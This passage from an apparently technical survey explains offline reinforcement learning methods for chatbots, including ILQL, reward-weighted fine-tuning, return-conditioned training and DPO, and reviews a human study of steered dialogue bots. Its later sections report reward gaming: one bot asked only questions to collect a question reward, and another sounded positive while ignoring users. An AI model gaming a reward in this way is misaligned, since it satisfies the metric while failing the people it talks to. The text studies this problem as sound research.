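which weights each token by its base probability and can never exceed the highest G. In the example with 20,000 worthless tokens, unit-variance errors in G now inflate the value by at most half a point on average, compared with 4 points for the hard maximum. This protection weakens as c shrinks, because dividing the reward by a smaller number enlarges its errors too, and the soft maximum moves closer to the hard one.

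The last repair lowers uncertain value estimates. Dropout switches off a random part of a network, so repeated runs give different predictions. Way Off-Policy learning uses dropout to get several predictions from the network that supplies the targets, and keeps the lowest. If one token's estimates are 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, its value becomes 1.9. If another's are −1, 1 and 4, its value becomes −1, even though 4 is the highest estimate for either token. This takes less memory than training several networks, but it can't correct an error that appears in every run.

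Jaques and colleagues tested the resulting bots in live chats with 80 people. Snell and colleagues later adapted Ψ-learning to GPT-2 and found that it was highly unstable and often produced incomprehensible output, though they say more careful tuning might have helped. Their higher discount factor may be part of the reason, since it lets errors build up over many more tokens.

A KL penalty can also be stricter than the data require. Levine and colleagues consider a log generated by a policy that chose actions at random. The log covers every action well, so the learner could safely always take the best one, but a KL penalty toward the random policy still discourages this. They suggest restricting the learner to actions that the log contains and letting it concentrate on the best of them.

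### Implicit language Q-learning

ILQL learns a second quantity, the state value V(s), from logged tokens alone, which lets it avoid the maximum over all tokens. The Q-network then trains on the target r + γV(s′), which never depends on the estimated value of a token that nobody chose.

If V were an ordinary average, it would describe how well the log's authors did, including their mistakes. ILQL therefore fits V by expectile regression, which minimises

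$$\big|\tau-\mathbf 1[u<0]\big|\,u^2,\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

The indicator **1**[u < 0] equals 1 when V is above Q and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, the loss weights errors in both directions equally, and V is the average of Q. At τ = 0.9, it weights errors where V is too low nine times as heavily as errors where V is too high, so V moves toward the value of the best logged choices. If one in ten logged continuations is worth 1 point and the rest are worth nothing, the average is 0.1, while the expectile is 0.21 at τ = 0.7, 0.5 at τ = 0.9 and 0.92 at τ = 0.99.

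This optimism applies only to the choice of token. The Q-network uses ordinary squared error, which averages over users' answers, so a joke that delights half of users and annoys the rest should not be valued as if every user liked it. In a real log, a given joke may appear only once in a given context, so the averaging depends on the network generalising across similar conversations.

Snell and colleagues tested a version in which one GPT-2 model learns to imitate the log and a second has two Q outputs and one V output. A third model, a slowly updated copy of the second, predicts two Q-values, and the lower one is used to fit V. Training takes about twice as long as ordinary supervised training.

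The imitation model still gives a small probability to almost every token, including some with badly wrong Q-values. ILQL therefore adds a conservative loss,

$$-\alpha\,\ln\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}},$$

which raises the Q-value of the logged token relative to all the others. This is the usual loss for next-token prediction, applied to Q-values. On its own it would turn them into log-probabilities, so with a large α, a high Q-value partly means that a token is common in the log. Snell and colleagues set α to 1 for a visual question game, 0.25 for Reddit comments and 0.0001 for the word game Wordle. They report that its exact value mattered little.

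To generate text, ILQL adjusts the imitation model's probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{w\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}.$$

Here π₀ is the imitation model, Q − V is the advantage, and w is the advantage weight, which Snell and colleagues call β. If "fine" has a probability of 0.20 and an advantage of −0.1, and "great" has a probability of 0.05 and an advantage of 0.5, then a weight of 4 gives them relative scores of 0.13 and 0.37, making "great" almost three times as likely as "fine". Developers can change w without retraining. Snell and colleagues tried values from 1 to 32, as well as an infinite weight, which makes the model always pick the token with the highest Q-value.

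### One step of improvement or several

Setting τ to 0.5 turns ILQL into a one-step method. It estimates how well the original speakers did after each choice, then favours the choices that turned out well for them. Monte Carlo regression, another one-step method, trains Q without bootstrapping, on the discounted reward that followed each choice. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* uses it alongside ILQL.

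One-step methods can miss a good plan if the people in the data usually carried it out badly. Snell and colleagues illustrate this with film reviews. Reviews that begin "The movie was" tend to be positive and those that begin "The movie wasn't" negative, but the most positive reviews also begin "The movie wasn't", as in "The movie wasn't just good, it was the best of the year."

Suppose every review that begins "The movie was" scores 0.4, while one in ten of those that begin "The movie wasn't" scores 1 and the rest score zero. A one-step method assigns "wasn't" a value of 0.1, so it selects "was". A multi-step method accounts for the steered model's ability to choose the good ending itself. At τ = 0.9 it assigns "wasn't" a value of 0.5 and selects it, but at τ = 0.7 the value is only 0.21, so it still selects "was".

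Multi-step learning can also combine parts of different conversations. In one logged conversation, a bot might calm an angry user and then give useless advice, while in another, a bot annoys the user but finally gives advice that works. If the network represents the two situations similarly, it can learn to calm the user and then give the good advice, even though no logged conversation contains both.

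Snell and colleagues tested the idea on Wordle, where a player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word. They built a log from a strong player, a mediocre one, and one that opened like the strong player but then played badly. On this artificial log, ILQL had a large advantage over the one-step version, more often giving the best moves the higher value. They also used 214,930 human games collected from Twitter. The tweets showed only the coloured feedback, so the team filled in words that fitted it. ILQL's advantage was much smaller on these games, with 2.13 wrong guesses per game compared with 2.23 for the one-step version.

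That is a reason to try the one-step method first. It does not build optimistic estimates on top of one another, so errors cannot accumulate that way, and it loses little when logged conversations that began well usually ended well.

### How close is ILQL to KL-regularised fine-tuning?

ILQL's output rule has the same form as the KL-regularised optimum, with w in place of 1/β and a learned advantage in place of the known reward for a finished reply. Brown and colleagues use the same relation in reverse during online training, calculating a token's Q-value from how much the model's probability for that token has already changed. But the formula gives the KL-regularised optimum only with the right values of Q and V, and ILQL learns different ones.

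ILQL's values leave out future KL penalties. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a choice between two branches to show what can go wrong when values omit them. The left branch always earns a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the base model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. The table gives the value of the right branch under several rules.

| Rule | Value of right branch | Higher-valued branch |
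|---|---|---|
| Average under the base model (one-step) | 0.05 | Left |
| Expectile at τ = 0.9 | 0.32 | Right |
| KL-regularised optimum, β = 1 | 0.08 | Left |
| KL-regularised optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.70 | Right |
| Hard maximum | 1.00 | Right |

The right branch is worth more when the penalty is weak enough for the steered model to pick the rare 1-point ending. ILQL at τ = 0.9 values the branch at 0.32 whether the penalty is weak or strong, because developers choose τ during training and w afterwards. Zhou and colleagues prove that the one-step rule chooses the left branch even as the penalty approaches zero, so it earns 0.1 when 1 point is available.

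Their own method learns the KL-regularised values. With it, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered 78.4% of grade-school maths problems correctly at a KL divergence of 2.65. With a method that used the one-step values, the model answered 77.8% correctly at a KL divergence of 6.39. The comparison doesn't include ILQL. The result is also not purely offline, because their method collects new data as it trains.

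*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) shows that adjusting each token's probability by its advantage under the policy that generated the data gives the best distribution over whole replies only in special cases. In general, finding that distribution requires values that account for the best KL-regularised continuation.

The output rule also magnifies errors in the learned advantage exponentially. With a weight of 8, overestimating a token's advantage by 0.5 multiplies its odds by about 55. ILQL starts from a model that imitates the log, so a small adjustment keeps the bot close to the people or models who wrote the log, which does not prevent rudeness if they were rude.

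### Scoring whole replies

Q-learning can also treat a whole reply as one action. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) trained a bot to sell items from Craigslist adverts. The reward was ten times the ratio of the sale price to the asking price, with a penalty of 20 if the negotiation ended in a rejection. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on logged negotiations generates five messages, the system adds five possible prices, and a Q-network scores all 25 combinations. Always choosing the highest-scoring combination made the bot repetitive, so CHAI samples one with probability proportional to e^Q.

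During training, the Q-learning target takes its maximum over candidates from the language model, which keeps strange text out of the target. One variant adds a conservative loss as a further safeguard, and another adds a KL penalty that keeps prices close to those in the log. Against five simulated buyers, all three versions each averaged about two-thirds of the asking price, counting failed sales as zero, while the language model alone averaged 21%. Verma and colleagues conclude that the choice of safeguard matters much less than combining a language model's proposals with learned scores.

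Choosing among five messages also limits how far the bot can depart from the language model, because the selection can make a message at most five times as likely as it was. A cheerful reply with a probability of 1% appears among the candidates only about 5% of the time, so the bot can't send it more often than that, however high its Q-value. Token-level methods don't have this limit, because they can raise the probability of the right words one at a time.

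They can also be faster. On one graphics card, Snell and colleagues measured 5 seconds per dialogue for ILQL, 12 for CHAI and 22 for a version of ILQL that scored whole replies. Preparing CHAI's candidate replies for training took another 30 hours. CHAI matched ILQL's best score in that test, but its results varied more with its settings.

In long conversations, treating each whole reply as one step has an advantage over treating each token as a step. Five replies of 20 tokens each make 100 token-level steps. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward at the end of the conversation is worth only 37% of its full value at the start. If each reply is one step, the reward is worth 95%, and estimation errors pass through five updates instead of 100.

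Recent work has adapted ILQL to whole replies. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) attaches small Q and V networks to the last token of each output, fits V by expectile regression and trains the agent to favour high-scoring outputs. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* replaces the single value with a separate estimate for each of several observed user behaviours. Developers can then check which reaction the model predicts for a reply, whereas a single Q-value gives only the predicted reward.

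## Can logged conversations be used without predicting future reward?

A model can learn from logged conversations without predicting future reward. Training can make recorded text more likely, much as in pretraining, with the rewards used to determine which replies the model imitates and how strongly. These methods have no Q-network, so they can't pass an overestimated value from one step to the next. But most of them score a reply by the outcome of the conversation it came from, which makes it hard to combine good replies from different conversations.

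### Imitating only the best replies

Filtered fine-tuning drops every reply that scored below a threshold h and trains on the rest with the usual next-token loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{filter}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D,\;r(x,y)\ge h}\big[\ln\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

where 𝒟 is the log. Researchers still use it. In *DiscoverLLM*, the system samples several replies at each turn of a simulated conversation, and the reward function picks the top-ranked ones for fine-tuning.

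Filtering discards low-scoring replies and ignores differences in reward among the rest. In the three-reply example, the flat, friendly and exuberant replies score 0, 1 and 2 points. Suppose the base model generated the logged replies and the threshold removes the flat one. The friendly reply's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.75 and the exuberant reply's from 0.10 to 0.25, so the friendly reply is still three times as common as the exuberant one, despite scoring half as much. The mean reward is 1.25 at a KL divergence of 0.92 nats. The KL-regularised optimum reaches the same mean reward at about 0.51 nats by keeping the flat reply at a probability of 0.19 and making the exuberant reply the most common, at 0.44.

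If a filter keeps a fraction p of the base model's replies to a prompt, a model that imitates the kept replies exactly has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats from the base model on that prompt. The divergence is 2.3 nats if the filter keeps the top 10% of replies and 4.6 nats if it keeps the top 1%.

The right threshold is hard to know in advance. Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, filtered a mixture of human replies and a model's own replies to customers. As they raised the threshold, the results improved and then fell. With no threshold, the model imitated its own replies, good and bad. The highest threshold left only the human replies, which the model had already trained on. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, point out that finding the best fraction to keep requires trying out the resulting policies,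 which a purely offline learner can't do.

### Asking for a high score

Return-conditioned training keeps the whole log and labels each choice with the reward that followed it. Chen and colleagues' Decision Transformer reads a sequence of states, actions and "returns-to-go", where the return-to-go R_t is the total reward from step t to the end. It learns to predict the logged action from the rest:

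$$\mathcal L_{\text{return}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\sum_t\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t,R_t)\Big].$$

To use the model, developers set a high target return and subtract each reward as it arrives. For dialogue, Sodhi and colleagues sorted the rewards into bins, gave each bin a token, and used the top bin's token when generating responses. A yes-or-no reward needs only two tokens.

The low-scoring replies stay in training, so the model can learn what separates them from the good ones. Binning discards only the differences within each bin. But in the three-reply example, requesting 2 points always produces the exuberant reply and requesting 1 point always produces the friendly one, so the target doesn't work like a KL coefficient.

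A larger problem is luck. With unlimited data, as Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show, the trained model follows Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(a\mid s,R)=\mu(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(R\mid s,a)}{P(R\mid s)},$$

where μ is the policy behind the log. Suppose one reply always earns 0.9 points, while another earns 1 point from one user in ten and nothing from the rest. A request for 1 point selects the second reply every time, and the bot averages 0.1.

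Asking for 0.9 would fix that case, but sometimes no target helps. Suppose a good reply succeeds with 90% of users but makes up 10% of the log, while a bad one succeeds with 10% and makes up the other 90%. The two appear equally often among the successes, so a model asked for success gives each reply half the time and succeeds with 50% of users instead of 90%. Training only on the successful conversations has the same result.

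Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return-conditioned training finds the best policy if outcomes are fully predictable, the log contains the best achievable return and developers condition the model on exactly that return. A sentiment program's score for the bot's own words is predictable, but a user's answer isn't, so the method is safer for making a bot sound cheerful than for improving its users' mood.

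### Weighting replies by reward

Instead of keeping or dropping a reply, training can count it more or less heavily. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, do this for short question-answering conversations. They give the derivation in an earlier version titled *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*. The expected reward of a new policy equals the average, over logged conversations, of the reward times a ratio u, which is the conversation's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. For long texts this ratio can be enormous. They replace u with 1 + ln u, which is never larger than u, so for non-negative rewards the result is a lower bound on the true expected reward. Apart from a constant, it is

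$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\Big[r(\tau)\sum_t\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where τ is a whole conversation and each action is a whole message. This is ordinary fine-tuning with every message multiplied by its conversation's reward.

The bound is exact when the new policy equals the old one, so raising J above its value for the old policy raises expected reward by at least as much. In the three-reply example, the best fit makes each probability proportional to the base probability times the reward, so the new probabilities are 0, 0.60 and 0.40. The lower bound on the mean reward is then about 0.99, and the actual mean is 1.40.

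Weights proportional to reward average out luck, since a joke that earns 2 points from half of users and nothing from the rest gets the same average weight as a reply that always earns 1. However, they depend on where the reward scale starts. Adding a point to all three rewards changes the fitted probabilities to 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, but would not change the KL-regularised optimum.

Mukherjee and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which takes each conversation's reward, subtracts the mean reward of several conversations about the same task, and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. Below-average conversations get negative weights, so training makes them less likely. The lower bound no longer holds. The loss also has no minimum, because the probability of a negatively weighted reply can always fall further. Their algorithm stops training after one pass through the data.

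They rightly criticise rival methods for using the reward only to build a dataset, which loses information. One rival fine-tunes on the best-scoring conversations, which requires a threshold. Another generates an alternative reply at each step and trains with DPO on the better and worse replies as a pair, so a pair scored 9 and 8 counts the same as a pair scored 9 and 1. Their claim that only their method optimises reward directly is weaker, because the method maximises a bound that they expect to be loose. It also has no coefficient for controlling the distance from the base model.

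### Exponential weights and the KL optimum

Exponential weights supply that control. To train a model to imitate the KL-regularised optimum π*, developers would ideally sample replies from it, which they can't do directly. But they can sample from the base model and give each reply the weight π*/π₀, which equals exp(r/β)/Z(x):

$$\mathcal L_{\exp}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\Big[\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\,\ln\pi(y\mid x)\Big].$$

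Minimising this loss gives exactly the KL-regularised optimum, given unlimited samples and a network that can represent π*. The model being trained does not need to generate any text.

*DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the result to maths problems on which a model gets up to five attempts. A frozen copy of the model makes all the attempts before training begins, and it receives a fixed message whenever an answer is wrong. The paper uses β = 0.1 because larger values had too little effect, while smaller ones put the weight on too few samples and made training less stable. Even at 0.1, an immediate success gets about 22,000 times the weight of a failure without repeated answers, so the method is close to filtering, except that it favours early successes over late ones.

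Weighting a limited set of samples can't make a reply more likely if that reply never appears in them. In the three-reply example, ten samples from the base model miss the exuberant reply 35% of the time. Exponential weighting of whole conversations also rewards luck, so it favours the joke that delights half of users over the reply that always earns 1 point. The fixed message in Mu and colleagues' experiments removes this problem, but the problem would return with real users.

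Some conversations also earn high rewards whatever the bot says. If replies to good news typically earn 2 points more than replies to bad news, then at β = 0.5 they get about 55 times the weight, and the model learns little about how to respond to bad news. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) subtract the average reward for the situation before taking the exponential. The weight becomes exp((R − V(s))/β), where R is the reward that followed the reply and V(s) is the average. This requires predicting the reward for each situation, but not for each possible reply. They also cap the weights, because a few can grow large enough to disrupt training. Mu and colleagues instead divide each weight by the average weight for the same problem.

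In *Leftover Lunch*, Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023) weight each reply by the advantage itself and discard replies whose advantage is negative. They also multiply this weight by the ratio of the reply's probability under the current model to its probability under the base model, clipped to stay near 1. One variant replaces the ratio with a KL penalty.

The table applies these rules to the three-reply example, assuming the base model wrote an unlimited log and training fits each rule exactly. The advantage row is for a version that leaves out the probability ratio and samples all remaining replies evenly. The last column gives the smallest divergence at which a policy could earn the same mean reward.

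| Rule | Flat | Friendly | Exuberant | Mean reward | KL (nats) | Smallest possible KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop replies that earn 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Ask for 2 points | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Weight by reward | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Weight by positive advantage | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Exponential weight, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

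The result is different if the logged replies didn't come from the base model. Exponential weights keep the trained model near the source of the data, so a log written by human support staff gives the KL-regularised optimum centred on the staff's distribution of replies. To centre it on the base model instead, each weight must be multiplied by π₀(y | x)/μ(y | x), the reply's probability under the base model divided by its probability under the source. He et al. use a softened version of this factor in online training, where both probabilities are known. The factor can be very large, reaching about a million if each of a reply's 20 tokens is twice as likely under the base model as under the source. When people wrote the log, μ(y | x) is also unknown.

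### Learning from pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive DPO's loss for labelled pairs of replies by solving the formula for the KL-regularised optimum for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x).$$

Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, so nobody can compute it. But the derivation assumes that preferences depend only on differences in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, people prefer reply y_w to reply y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both replies answer the same message, so the Z terms cancel. Putting the model being trained in place of π* and maximising the probability of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss:

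$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big].$$

In the three-reply example, a reward difference of 1 means that people prefer the friendly reply to the flat one 73% of the time. At β = 1, the optimal policy raises the friendly reply's probability from 0.30 to 0.38 and lowers the flat one's from 0.60 to 0.28. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.23 and −0.77, which differ by exactly 1, the reward difference. DPO finds the same probabilities by matching the 73% preference rate, without using reward values.

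DPO is therefore both an offline method and a form of KL-regularised fine-tuning. It trains only on logged preference pairs, without generating new responses, but it solves the same KL-regularised problem, with the same β. The loss has no separate KL penalty because, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the constraint enters implicitly through the reference model.

Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Every pair starts training with a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.12 when the term inside σ reaches 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

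DPO discards how strong each preference is. Enough labels on similar pairs would show that people choose the friendly reply 73% of the time. But most pairs have only one label, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the model favours the chosen reply more strongly. How far the model moves therefore depends on when training stops as well as on β.

DPO also needs two replies to the same message, and an ordinary chat log contains only one. A company would have to generate a second reply and have a person or program compare the two. Reward-weighted training can use the single reply. If an unknown model wrote the pairs, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning a model on the preferred replies and using that as the reference, which also changes the model from which DPO measures distance.

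### Combining good moves from different conversations

In the earlier example of the angry user, one logged bot calms the user and then gives useless advice, while another annoys the user and then gives advice that works. If only a calm user with working advice earns a high reward, neither conversation earns one. Filtering by reward then either drops both conversations or keeps both, including their mistakes. Return-conditioned training has no high-scoring conversation with an angry user to learn from. Weighting whole conversations gives a bot's mistake the same credit as its good move. Multi-step Q-learning can still combine the first bot's calming reply with the second bot's working advice.

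Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return-conditioned training can fail at this even with unlimited data. In ordinary cases, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. If the logged bot makes the right move half the time, only one in 32 five-turn conversations will have the right move at every turn, and only one in 1,024 ten-turn conversations will.

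Another test used a simulated point that had to get around a wall, with logs in which no single path led from the start to the goal. Decision Transformer failed even on the easier of two logs, because it used the whole history, and no logged history like the one it needed had reached the goal. A simpler return-conditioned model that used only the current position did almost as well on that log as methods that learn values, but failed on the harder one. Chatbots also use the whole conversation, so they could have the same problem, although a pretrained language model may be better at recognising when two different histories have led to much the same situation.

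Sodhi and colleagues suspect that dialogue rarely needs this kind of combination. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so different paths never meet at a point where they could be joined. That is a good argument for single replies, which is what they tested. It is weaker over several turns, because a calm user is in much the same state however the bot calmed them. Combination is also unnecessary if each reply has its own score, such as one from a sentiment program, and the goal is only to make each reply score well. Training can then select or weight replies one at a time. DPO can also combine moves if the people labelling each pair consider where the reply will lead, but they are then predicting the future reward themselves.

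Recent work has not removed this limitation. The August 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls it the central limitation of Decision Transformers and lists variants designed to address it, including QDT, which reintroduces Q-learning. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* learns one weight for each whole conversation, real or synthetic. Separate weights for each step could preserve the good parts of a conversation of mixed quality, but the paper leaves them to future work.

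Mu and colleagues avoid part of the credit problem by training only on the last answer in each series, since the checker has already rejected the earlier ones. This worked better than weighting every answer, but a conversation about someone's bad week has no checker to mark which replies were wrong. They acknowledge that their method can only strengthen behaviour that the frozen model already showed. Generating a fresh set of attempts partway through training brought a modest improvement but made the method less offline.

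## What did the first test with human users find?

Jaques and colleagues found in 2020 that offline RL could teach a chatbot to draw more laughter and positive sentiment from the people it talked to, but those people rated the steered bots lower than the base model.

The team's belief that it was the first to train dialogue models on real human interactions with offline RL holds only for free, live conversation. Kandasamy, Bachrach and colleagues had already trained restaurant-recommendation bots offline in *Batch Policy Gradient Methods for Improving Neural Conversation Models* (2017). Five bots wrote replies within 1,216 recorded conversations, and crowd workers scored each reply from 0 to 2. The researchers used these scores to train two other bots, then asked workers to compare each bot's replies from before and after training. Both improved, with strong evidence for one (p = 0.0002 on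 a paired rank test) and weak evidence for the other (p = 0.08). But the workers judged single replies and never talked to the bots, so the test couldn't show how well the bots performed over a whole conversation.

### How the study worked

Jaques and colleagues trained more than 40 small dialogue models on film scripts and casual Reddit conversations, then put them online for people to chat with. Users could vote any reply up or down. The team collected 46,061 exchanges, each pairing a user's message with a bot's response. They removed profanities, one-character responses and invalid inputs, which left 45,179.

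Next came the choice of reward. The team computed 30 candidate scores and checked which were higher for replies that users had voted up. Conversation length and specificity were not. Eight scores went into the combined reward:

| Reward | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | Positive emotion in the user's answer, as scored by the emoji program | 0.10 |
| User laughter | Strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the user's answer | 0.10 |
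| Bot sentiment | Positive emotion in the bot's own reply | 0.10 |
| Bot question | A question word and a question mark | 0.10 |
| Word similarity | Words that the bot shares with the user | 0.15 |
| Sentence similarity | Closeness in meaning between the bot's reply and the user's message | 0.15 |
| Utterance repetition | Fewer repeated words within a reply | 0.15 |
| Conversation repetition | Fewer repeated words across the conversation | 0.15 |

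The base model was VHRED, a recurrent network with 76.6 million parameters, which is small by today's standards. Every offline RL model started from its weights. Training one took about 30 minutes on a single graphics card, while training the base model took six hours. The models with a KL penalty used a coefficient of 2.

The team chatted with the bots to choose among three stopping points for each bot and among three sets of reward weights. Training used only the log, but the team needed new conversations to pick the final models.

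For the final test, 80 crowd workers talked to the bots for at least six turns each and gave 600 ratings. They scored quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7, so a bot's total could range from 5 to 35.

### Better reactions, worse ratings

The table shows the results for the combined reward. The last two columns are z-scores, the number of standard deviations above or below an average. Elicited reward measures the positive reactions a bot drew from users.

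| Model | Total rating | Diversity | Votes | Elicited reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.03 | 4.05 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Plain Q-learning | 8.70 | 1.15 | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Plain Q-learning, lowest of several dropout estimates | 9.38 | 1.60 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 10.17 | 3.22 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| KL-control Q | 12.18 | 2.65 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| KL-control Ψ | 11.30 | 2.30 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

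The two offline methods with a KL penalty received significantly higher ratings than the other offline methods (p < 0.005). KL-control Ψ drew the most positive reactions of any model, 0.29 standard deviations above the base model. The paper gives no margin of error for these elicited rewards, so it is hard to tell how much of that gain is noise.

The loss in ratings is clearer. KL-control Q scored 3.85 points below the base model and KL-control Ψ scored 4.73 points below it, and neither model's 95% confidence interval overlaps with the base model's. Users also gave the base model the best votes. The team had chosen its rewards because they were higher for replies that users voted up, but it observed this link in replies from ordinary bots. The link can weaken when a bot produces high-scoring replies all the time.

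Users also gave the base model low ratings. It averaged 3.2 out of 7, below the middle of the scale, and its replies scored only 2.43 for relatedness to what the user had written.

Way Off-Policy learning uses dropout estimates to lower uncertain values, but these estimates did little by themselves. Jaques and colleagues credit them with a modest improvement in fluency, but in their main results, adding them to plain Q-learning lowered fluency from 2.85 to 2.15. The total score rose by 0.68, well within the margin of error.

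### An older set of ratings

The 2020 paper's appendix presents a second set of results as a replication, using a larger base model trained with feature regularisation. These ratings had already appeared in the 2019 preprint, for which Jaques and colleagues trained on 14,232 exchanges and collected 718 ratings from 90 people. They come from a separate study that preceded the one in the table above. Because the preprint and the appendix report the same ratings, they count as one study.

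The drop in ratings was about as large in the older study. The base model scored 18.59, KL-control Ψ 14.67 and KL-control Q 13.98. Batch-constrained Q-learning came last with 10.58. (The paper prints a total of 11.91 for plain Q-learning, though its five ratings add up to 10.92.)

The gain in users' reactions was much smaller. KL-control Ψ and plain Q-learning with dropout estimates both had an elicited reward of 0.03, against −0.05 for the base model. So both studies support the finding that offline RL made the bots worse to talk to, but the evidence that it drew better reactions comes mostly from the later study.

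### Distance from the base model

Jaques and colleagues also plotted each policy's KL divergence from the base model during training. Models trained without a KL penalty moved away quickly and kept going, while those trained with one stayed closer throughout, which is the penalty's purpose. The penalty also seems to have improved ratings, since KL-control Q scored about 3 points higher than the versions of Q-learning without it.

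The plot also helps explain why batch-constrained Q-learning had the lowest fluency of all, 1.49, along with the highest diversity of any offline method. The low fluency was surprising because the method picks each token from candidates that the base model proposes. The team's explanation is that the Q-network had no KL penalty of its own. As it drifted from the base model, its value estimates for ordinary language became unrealistic, and it chose badly among plausible candidates. The replies were varied because they were close to random. Jaques and colleagues add that they had to leave out the part of the original method that adjusts the candidates, which works only for continuous actions and may be important.

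The study reports only one strength of KL penalty, so it can't show whether a stronger penalty would have kept most of the gain in users' reactions while lowering ratings less.

### The bot that only asked questions

The question reward gave half a point for a question word, such as "what" or "how", and half a point for a question mark, even if the sentence made no sense. The plain Q-learning bot exploited this by asking only questions, and every message ran to the 30-token limit. Users gave it 1.15 for diversity, where 1 is the lowest possible score, but its elicited reward was still slightly higher than the base model's.

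This exploit also appeared in online training, so the log isn't the cause. Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019) trained each dialogue model in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* on conversations with a fixed copy of itself. One model used REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm that makes each word more or less likely according to the reward that followed it. When the team rewarded this model for asking questions, it quickly learned to repeat a single question. Users rated it 2.45 for diversity, the lowest score among the ten bots that were each trained on a single reward.

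A KL penalty discourages long strings of questions, since the base model seldom writes them. When Jaques and colleagues trained a bot with the penalty on the question reward alone, it received a total of 14.05 and a diversity rating of 2.63. The bot was still far less varied than the base model, but clearly different from the one trained with plain Q-learning.

### Why did the bots repeat themselves?

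Both KL-control bots repeated themselves more than the base model did, within single messages and over whole conversations. In one published chat, a bot wrote "i'm so excited, and i'm so excited to meet new people". Their lower diversity ratings account for more than a third of the gap between each bot's total rating and the base model's.

This is surprising because two of the eight rewards, with 30% of the total weight, were for avoiding repetition. Jaques and colleagues suspect that their log was too small and that the bots settled on the narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards in it.

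The log may also have contained few examples of the kind of repetition a new bot would produce. Its earlier messages came from more than 40 other bots, which each tended to use different phrases. If a new bot overused a phrase, the log would rarely have included a conversation in which the bot's side had already used it twice, so the new bot had little chance to learn that a third use would score badly. Training a bot against a copy of itself produces such conversations, and repetition did fall when Saleh and colleagues rewarded their online models for avoiding it. This is only suggestive, because their training differed in other ways too.

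### One reward at a time

Jaques and colleagues trained eight more bots on the same log with Way Off-Policy learning, each for one kind of reward. One bot's reward was users' votes, and another's combined the two repetition scores.

| Reward | Total rating | Diversity | Elicited reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less repetition | 15.48 | 2.95 | 0.05 |
| Word similarity | 14.60 | 2.98 | −0.18 |
| Users' votes | 14.53 | 2.88 | −0.07 |
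| User sentiment | 14.40 | 2.90 | 0.05 |
| User laughter | 14.28 | 3.05 | 0.01 |
| Bot question | 14.05 | 2.63 | 0.09 |
| Sentence similarity | 12.85 | 2.38 | −0.11 |
| Bot sentiment | 12.05 | 1.88 | 0.14 |

The bot trained to sound positive had the lowest total score of the eight bots but the highest elicited reward. Users gave it 3.20 for empathy, about the same as the base model's 3.08, but only 1.88 for both diversity and relatedness. They seem to have found it pleasant but monotonous, with replies that had little to do with what they had written.

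Ghandeharioun and colleagues had seen a hint of this earlier, when bots talked to copies of themselves. They warned that exploiting sentiment in that setting lowers users' ratings, especially for diversity.

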